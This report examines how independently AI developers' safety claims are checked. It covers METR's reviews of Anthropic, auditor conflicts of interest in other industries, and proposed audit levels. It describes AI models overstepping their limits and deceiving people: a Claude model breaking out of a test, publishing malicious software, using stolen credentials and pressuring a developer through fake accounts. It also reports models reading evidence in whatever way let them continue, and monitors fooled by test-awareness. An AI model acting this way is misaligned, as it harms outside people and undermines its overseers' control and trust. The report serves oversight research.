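By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing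 examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

| Anthropic's report | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's conclusion | METR's main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Very low risk | Agreed | Limited capabilities and experience with earlier models |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low risk | Agreed, with several weak subclaims | Anthropic's evidence, plus weeks of public use without a major incident |
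| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low risk | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | Tests and experience after release |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Low risk | Agreed as a best guess | Limited capabilities |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Low risk, warning threshold not crossed | Low risk, but threshold plausibly crossed | Extensive non-public data |

METR agreed with the overall risk rating every time, which is evidence that Anthropic's conclusions were reasonable. But the two organisations often agreed for different reasons, and METR's may not hold for future models. One was that the models had limited capabilities, which is reassuring only until the next big improvement. Another was weeks of safe public use, which can't inform the decision to release a model and won't exist for a model that stays inside the company. "Low" is also such a broad rating that two evaluators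 could disagree considerably about the risk and still both choose it.

The reviews differed in how much METR could check. The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. After the 2025 review, METR had warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to mislead it.

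### Disagreement about the speed of research

Outside review made the biggest difference to estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic reported in August that the speedup was significant. Webull reports that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace, but had become less confident about this. Anthropic therefore concluded that its models had not reached the threshold for additional safeguards.

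METR then examined extensive non-public data and found, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a separate assessment the same day, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of this speedup to AI's help with the research.

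The two estimates measure slightly different things. Models could improve twice as fast because the company bought more computing power, even if AI did not help its researchers. METR also had data from up to three months after the period covered by the August report. But Anthropic soon moved closer to METR's position, stating on 10 November in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

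In this case an outsider, METR, reached a less favourable conclusion than the developer, Anthropic, on a question with practical consequences. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to do this, so more capable models or better public tests would not have been enough. Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The terms did allow METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

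### The incident that an internal search missed

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events, scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that its earlier search had missed. These transcripts showed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January 2026 while Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access,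 and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The discovery of the fourth incident suggests that outside investigators can be useful before they examine anything, because preparing for them forces a company to check whether its records are complete. METR didn't discover the incident itself, and Anthropic might eventually have found it without an outside investigation. This account comes only from Anthropic, which had little to gain by inventing a failure of its own search.

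The much wider search is reassuring, though not completely, because Claude may miss some of the same things when reviewing transcripts as when producing them. Anthropic found an example when it tested new monitors that read the chain of thought after the event. The monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the misbehaving model's reasoning led them to conclude that it was in a simulation and therefore doing no harm.

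### A convenient first explanation

In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a secret from a simulated computer network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but an error in the test setup gave it access. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

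In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it knew about as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the real internet as part of the simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the company, including a letter to Congress that called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

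By September, Anthropic had done experiments that pointed to a different explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the internet was real hardly affected the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless. It also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

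Anthropic's first explanation suited the company because it attributed the incidents to the set-up rather than the model. Anthropic says it made the mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. This may well be true, but self-interest could have produced the same error, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Anthropic also issued the correction, about six weeks after the original statement.

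A separate incident allows a comparison with an outsider's interpretation. UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for one of its hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. These included using fake accounts to pressure a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

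Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses in October. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could be due to better training or to the models being more aware that they were being tested.

Anthropic had already suggested in September that better training was responsible for the improvement, which is the more flattering explanation. When it recreated the kind of task that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, in a simulation of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying its results to the real world. One way to separate the explanations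 would be to remove remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, as researchers did with o3, and see whether the improvement disappears.

### When developers report bad news

Developers' own tests sometimes lead to decisions that cost them money. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. This is consistent with OpenAI having fixed the problem, although Gray Swan didn't test the shelved model.

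This is good evidence that an in-house evaluation can stop a release, but weaker evidence about what happens when safety and profit conflict. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was under close scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face. Safety and profit conflicted more in Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview, since many customers would have paid for the hacking skills that made it dangerous.

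Anthropic's August report also contains a lot of bad news. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its ratings for two of four threats, though neither went above "low". It raised one of them after finding a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous requests. The gap involved known types of chemical and biological weapons and had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company also disclosed that it had trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had at one point run without monitoring.

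Mowshowitz wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but not that Anthropic would choose to reveal them all. He added that this assumes the company had not left out the worst. Anthropic was also cautious in rating the risk from misalignment. Its argument implied that the risk was very low, but the company rated it "low" because it was uncertain about the argument.

These disclosures are evidence against the idea that developers report only what suits them. But developers can't disclose a problem until someone finds it, and eleven months is a long time for a safeguard to fail unnoticed.

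### The value of inside knowledge

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, argues that in-house teams know their systems best. Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents supports this. The company's researchers could rerun an unreleased model from any point in a transcript, read its activations and search years of training data for the origin of the biased reasoning. An outsider with black-box access could have done very little of this.

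In-house teams can also make changes before a model is released, whereas outside evaluators can only recommend them. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a new test, and it added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

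But people who know a system well may share assumptions about it. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. This combination turned out to be dangerous, and Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

Developers' inside knowledge is a strong reason for them to do most of the testing, but a much weaker reason for them to be the only people who interpret the results. In its November review, METR interpreted Anthropic's data as an outsider and reached a less favourable conclusion about the warning threshold than Anthropic had in August.

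### Why selected cases can't show how common bias is

These cases can't show how often developers' self-assessments are too favourable. They became public because a journalist was interested, an outsider was suspicious or a company decided to disclose something. They leave out mistakes that nobody noticed and most of the ordinary evaluations that were correct.

Suppose a developer makes 100 claims about its models and 20 are too optimistic. If outsiders check ten claims that look suspicious, they might find that six are too optimistic, which suggests a rate of 60% rather than the true 20%. If they check ten that the developer chose because it was sure about them, they might find none. For the same reason, a company that publishes its mistakes will look worse than one that hides them. Much of the evidence about Anthropic exists because Anthropic published it or gave METR access, so it doesn't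 show that Anthropic's self-assessments are less reliable than its competitors'.

Claims are also hard to count if nobody has stated them precisely. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could clearly confirm or refute, and that the methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control are far from settled. If Anthropic calls a risk "low" and no catastrophe follows, the rating could still have been too optimistic.

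A better study would start with specific predictions, such as the share of 500 tasks on which a new model will cheat. Developers would record their results before any outsider tested the model. An outside group would then choose some of the claims at random, repeat the tests with the same instructions and publish every comparison. Suppose the results clearly disagreed in 20 cases, and the developers' result was more flattering in 17 of them. If mistakes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this favourable to the developers would happen only about 0.1% of the time.

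Comparing developers' evaluations with outsiders' would show where they disagree, but not who is right, since outsiders can also be wrong or biased. It would help to plant known flaws in models, give the same models to in-house and outside teams, and compare what each team finds. Researchers could also tell some randomly chosen teams that a bad result would delay a product, much as researchers have varied who pays examiners in other industries. This would measure the effect of the incentive separately from differences in skill and access.

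Developers would also need to keep a complete record of their tests, including those they didn't publish. Nobody could tell from Meta's score on Chatbot Arena that the company had tried 27 versions. With the full record, researchers could compare published and unpublished results and calculate how much selective publication had changed the reported performance.

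## Whether paid or connected examiners stay independent

An outside evaluator may still depend on the company whose model it examines. The developer may choose the evaluator, pay it, or decide whether to invite it back. Nobody has measured how much such ties change the findings of AI evaluators, but researchers have measured the effect of similar ties on pollution audits, bond ratings and drug trials.

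### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). A 1996 court order required many of the state's dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The regulator could close a factory that filed no report and strike off an auditor who filed a false one. But factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

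The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible factories around the state's two largest cities for a reformed system. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

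Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories that were still under the usual system. The table shows approximate results for all pollutants in that final season.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

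The reform therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the usual system, auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously close to the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. A factory that only just complies attracts less attention than one that looks very clean, and inventing a reading costs less than taking a real one.

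Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance when the factory hadn't hired it. The problem was therefore not limited to a few dishonest firms, and finding more honest auditors would probably have helped less than changing who hired them.

Factories under the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The 0.21 estimate is less certain than the effect on reporting, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party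 audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own research centre, describes a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants, but in the paper the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because factories only modestly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than 50%.

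### Why the reforms worked together

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution under the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests the pay affected what was reported. But they did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

They do give good reasons to think that the reforms depended on each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor who honestly reports a violation has a 50% chance of losing further work from the factory worth 100,000 rupees. Honesty then costs the auditor 50,000 rupees on average. If re-checks expose 20% of false reports and each exposure costs the auditor 100,000 rupees, lying costs only 20,000 on average, so the auditor still does better by lying.

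When someone other than the factory assigns the auditor, the auditor no longer loses future work by being honest, and even occasional re-checks make lying unprofitable. The factory would then have to offer a bribe of more than 20,000 rupees, whereas without re-checks a very small bribe would be enough. Higher pay alone would achieve little, because the auditor could keep the money and report the same false numbers.

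### Bond ratings before and after a change in who paid

Large firms with reputations to protect might behave better than the Gujarat auditors, who worked cheaply for small and medium-sized factories. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) tested this in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* with a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes the incentives of one group but not another. They studied two agencies that rate how likely companies are to repay their bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it began charging issuers too.

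The researchers compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one of the two charging issuers. After S&P also switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a whole category. This lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the expected fee was higher or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

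This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment, because S&P may have changed other things in 1974. But a general change in its methods would not explain why only those bonds benefited. The comparison also can't show which ratings were right, since S&P might have been too harsh before. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang that did compare accuracy, between two teams at a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt products was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the disagreement between the teams predicted later downgrades.

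Charging investors instead of issuers for credit ratings may only change the direction of the bias. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Some investors must hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so they gain when a high-return bond gets a good rating.

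Ownership can matter even when nobody pays for a particular result. Two large shareholders together owned about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds from companies in which these shareholders also had important investments. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. These last two studies are drafts and show only correlations, but both suggest that a ban on fees from the examined company would leave other conflicts of interest in place.

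### Industry-sponsored drug trials

Medicine has far more studies to compare. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. It expresses the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

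| What the review compared | Risk ratio for sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that matched the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

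The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The review found no difference on the other standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. It concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results through biases that these checks don't detect.

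Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways funding could bias results, including the choice of question, study design, selective reporting and a favourable spin on the conclusions. For example, a company could run an otherwise sound trial that compares its new drug with too small a dose of a rival's.

The senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence of bias definitive, which seems too strong because the review rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly for products they already have good reason to expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. But this wouldn't explain why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often.

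For AI, this means a sound test doesn't guarantee a fair conclusion. If an evaluator calls a model's risk "low", readers have to check both whether the evaluator ran the tests properly and whether the results support that word.

### Who pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators have different policies on who may fund them. METR accepts no funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes had earlier written, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to such donations if they came from people below senior decision-making level and made up less than half of its funding. AVERI, which promotes audits of frontier developers, has accepted funding from employees of AI companies.

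A donation from an employee is different from a payment by the company. The donor may own shares that would lose value after a damaging audit, but may also be giving because of worries about the employer. Readers can't tell what motivates the donor, so METR's present policy is easier to trust, but it makes fundraising harder for an organisation that has to compete with AI companies' salaries.

Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets some limits. The price can't depend on the findings, Apollo won't take other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in evaluating it.

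These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, and fees could fund far more evaluation than donations can. But the rules don't remove the incentive that distorted the audits in Gujarat, because a developer that pays the same fee whatever the result can still hire someone else next time. There's no evidence that this has biased Apollo's work, but the Gujarat and bond studies are good reasons to worry about the arrangement as it becomes more common.

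### Personal ties and a small profession

Examiners who refuse money can still have personal ties to AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. It also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished.

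The reply means that he was not on the board while the investigators were working. His seat would create a clearer conflict in any future investigation of OpenAI, though METR could assign other people to that work. METR promises to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflicts it can't remove. Nothing in Curi's article suggests that the marriage affected the findings.

Critics also object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long been interested in AI risk. These ties could bias evaluators in the opposite direction from ties to developers, since someone who already believes that AI is very dangerous may be too ready to find danger. If an evaluator's friends, donors and future employers all share that belief, a reassuring finding could hurt the evaluator socially or professionally. An evaluator with ties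 to both developers and their critics is under pressure from both sides, and there's no reason to expect the pressures to cancel out.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Barnes says companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR needs to hire people who might otherwise work for those companies.

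The shortage of unconnected experts is a good reason not to exclude everyone who has a connection. An independent evaluator who doesn't understand how developers train models could miss serious problems. But connections can still do harm, so the shortage is also a reason to disclose them, keep people away from cases in which they have a direct stake, and train more evaluators.

Firms from outside this community could also help. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI for its clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and neglect issues such as how often a model creates security flaws. Such firms probably have fewer personal ties to AI developers, but they depend on clients for income.

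### Access as a kind of payment

METR refuses developers' money but still depends on them for permission and models. It also uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies, for its general research as well as its evaluations. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. Such computing can be valuable, as with the $400,000 worth that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation.

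Access affects an evaluator's incentives much as a fee does. If a critical report makes the next invitation less likely, even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to soften its findings. A reader of the *Brief independent investigation* made this argument on LessWrong, noting that OpenAI could respond to an unwelcome report by refusing future access or no longer supplying free computing. OpenAI also chose its examiners. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood Research to do the analysis, which came out on the same day as OpenAI's own account.

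The same reader praised the investigators' work but wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent. That goes too far. Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors, and bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, though these examples are not very reassuring.

Access also comes with restrictions on what evaluators can say. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR said that nobody should describe those projects as audits. Its terms have improved greatly since then, but METR still tells staff to base their comments about developers only on public information (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). For example, staff should avoid saying that no company is close to having a certain ability, except in official communications.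 Such rules are a reasonable condition for seeing confidential material, but they mean the outsiders who know most about a company often can't speak freely about it.

Better oversight tools would reduce this dependence, because an investigator would no longer have to use the developer's model to read transcripts, though the developer would still have to provide the transcripts.

### What carries over to AI

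The Gujarat result most relevant to AI is that the same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them. Whether a particular evaluator is honest may therefore matter less than who chooses and pays it and whether anyone checks its work.

The bond study suggests that a real bias would be hard to notice. The researchers could detect the small rise in S&P's ratings because two agencies had rated the same bonds for years. AI evaluators have published only a handful of comparable reviews. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the speed of AI research shows that an evaluator can reach an unwelcome conclusion even when it depends on the developer for access. But one case can't rule out a small tendency to give developers the benefit of the doubt.

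Other parts of the evidence carry over less well to AI. Anyone with the right instrument and access to a factory can measure its pollution again, and Gujarat's re-checkers used the same methods as the auditors. The law also set a numerical limit, which left less room to argue about what a reading meant than there is about what "low" risk from an AI model means. Bond ratings are judgements too, but they can be tested over the years against whether many companies repay their debts, while ratings of catastrophic risk can't be tested regularly in this way.

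The number of examiners matters too. Duflo and colleagues had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, so they could assign auditors at random and replace bad ones. Very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model thoroughly. Choosing randomly among three or four groups whose staff know each other would stop a developer picking the most lenient one, but it would do much less to remove personal ties.

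AI developers with the most to hide could also decline a voluntary evaluation. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits and threatened closure, around 30% of the factories in the experiment filed no report in a typical year. Some had closed or claimed that the rule didn't apply to them, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty factories were avoiding audits under the usual system.

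If the public can use a model, a second group can repeat some of an evaluator's tests on the same version, and the evaluator will be more careful if it knows this could happen. For a withheld model, the second group would need the same permission as the first, from a company that may not want another opinion. The company could instead let the second group examine a random sample of the first group's transcripts, but this would only show whether the first group had interpreted its evidence fairly, not what the model would have done in tests that nobody ran.

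## Rules and arrangements for independent evaluation

Most outside evaluators have examined frontier developers by invitation. A law or a public commitment could oblige developers to accept outside evaluation, but this will achieve little if a developer can pick a lenient evaluator and show it almost nothing. The value of an evaluation depends largely on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what access is guaranteed, and who sees the findings.

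### What counts as an audit

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a definition of a frontier AI audit: a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. By this definition, Gray Swan's tests of public models are useful evaluations but not audits.

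If a developer claims that its filters block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, an auditor can test the filters to check the figure, but deciding whether 99% is good enough requires a standard. When the paper appeared, no generally accepted criteria were detailed enough for frontier AI.

The audit should cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. Developers run internal research models, previews for partners and special versions for customers alongside their public products. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so an auditor could have truthfully cleared every product OpenAI sold and still missed that model. Findings can also go out of date when a developer gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to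 come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them changes.

The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which would gain work or access if developers accepted such audits. That is a reason to look closely at the details, which are more modest than one might expect given those interests.

### Four levels of assurance

The main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how far an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

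| Level | What the auditor gets | Time and rough cost | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, chains of thought, the option to switch filters off, a few internal documents | Usually a few weeks; $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
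| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Months; $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Secret systems or training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
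| AAL-4, very high | Full access to the company, its training data and its hardware, with surprise inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to a computing limit even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; compromised chips |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which could be defined as those that, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time.

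In January, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year. METR's study of four companies soon went beyond AAL-1 in some ways, since it covered internal models and put a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. The paper estimated early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon.

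A big obstacle at these levels is compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's chips were used for so that it can't hide a large training run. A company with 100,000 chips would have 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the company's logs account for only 65 million, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing 7 million chip-hours would be enough for about 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in Anthropic's June policy proposal. The chips may have been idle or broken, but the auditor would need evidence of that, and a company set on cheating could forge the logs. AAL-4 would therefore require records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and physical checks of the hardware.

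None of the four levels requires auditors to train a frontier model. Higher levels need more time, access and authority. Specialised overseers could help a great deal at AAL-2 and AAL-3, where auditors have far more logs and documents than they could read.

The cost estimates are very uncertain and may be too low for some work. The $400,000 of computing that the Hugging Face investigators used would take up most of the budget for an AAL-1 audit unless the developer supplied it.

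### Choosing and paying the auditor

Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay to be independent of the audit's result, but recognise that this isn't enough. They also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that audit firms not depend heavily on a single client.

This last rule is hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get 16.7% of its income from each. To get below 10%, it would need at least eleven such clients or a lot of other business. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit.

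Alternatively, someone else could pay, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or the whole industry through a levy. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but only up to the limit of the policy. They therefore have much less reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $1 trillion, and some already exclude harm from AI. A levy would avoid this problem, although someone would still have to decide which auditor got the money. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is so little evidence about them, but they asked for progress by the end of 2026. The reform that worked in Gujarat, which combined random assignment, central payment and re-checks, seems like the best starting point for a trial.

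The company's board and relevant executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would improve on METR's arrangement, which let companies drop out unannounced.

### The White House accord

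The most prominent commitment to outside evaluation so far is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX reached with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models, staff with the power to enforce them, outside assessment, and review by an independent board committee. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce them.

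The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they are to announce how they will introduce controls that stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

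The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the minimum standards it is supposed to check. If the board committee meets on time, the auditor will have had about a month to work, which is enough for an AAL-1 assessment but not a deeper one.

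Desai's (2026) more basic objection, in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Customers could still take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

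Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI, so she would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. But her description of the gap fits what is known about the accord, and Brundage and colleagues had warned about the same problem months before the accord existed. Her interest matters more when judging her proposed solution. Accreditation could ensure that an assessor documents its methods and discloses its clients, but it wouldn't show that the assessor could find a hidden behaviour in a language model. Desai herself writes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

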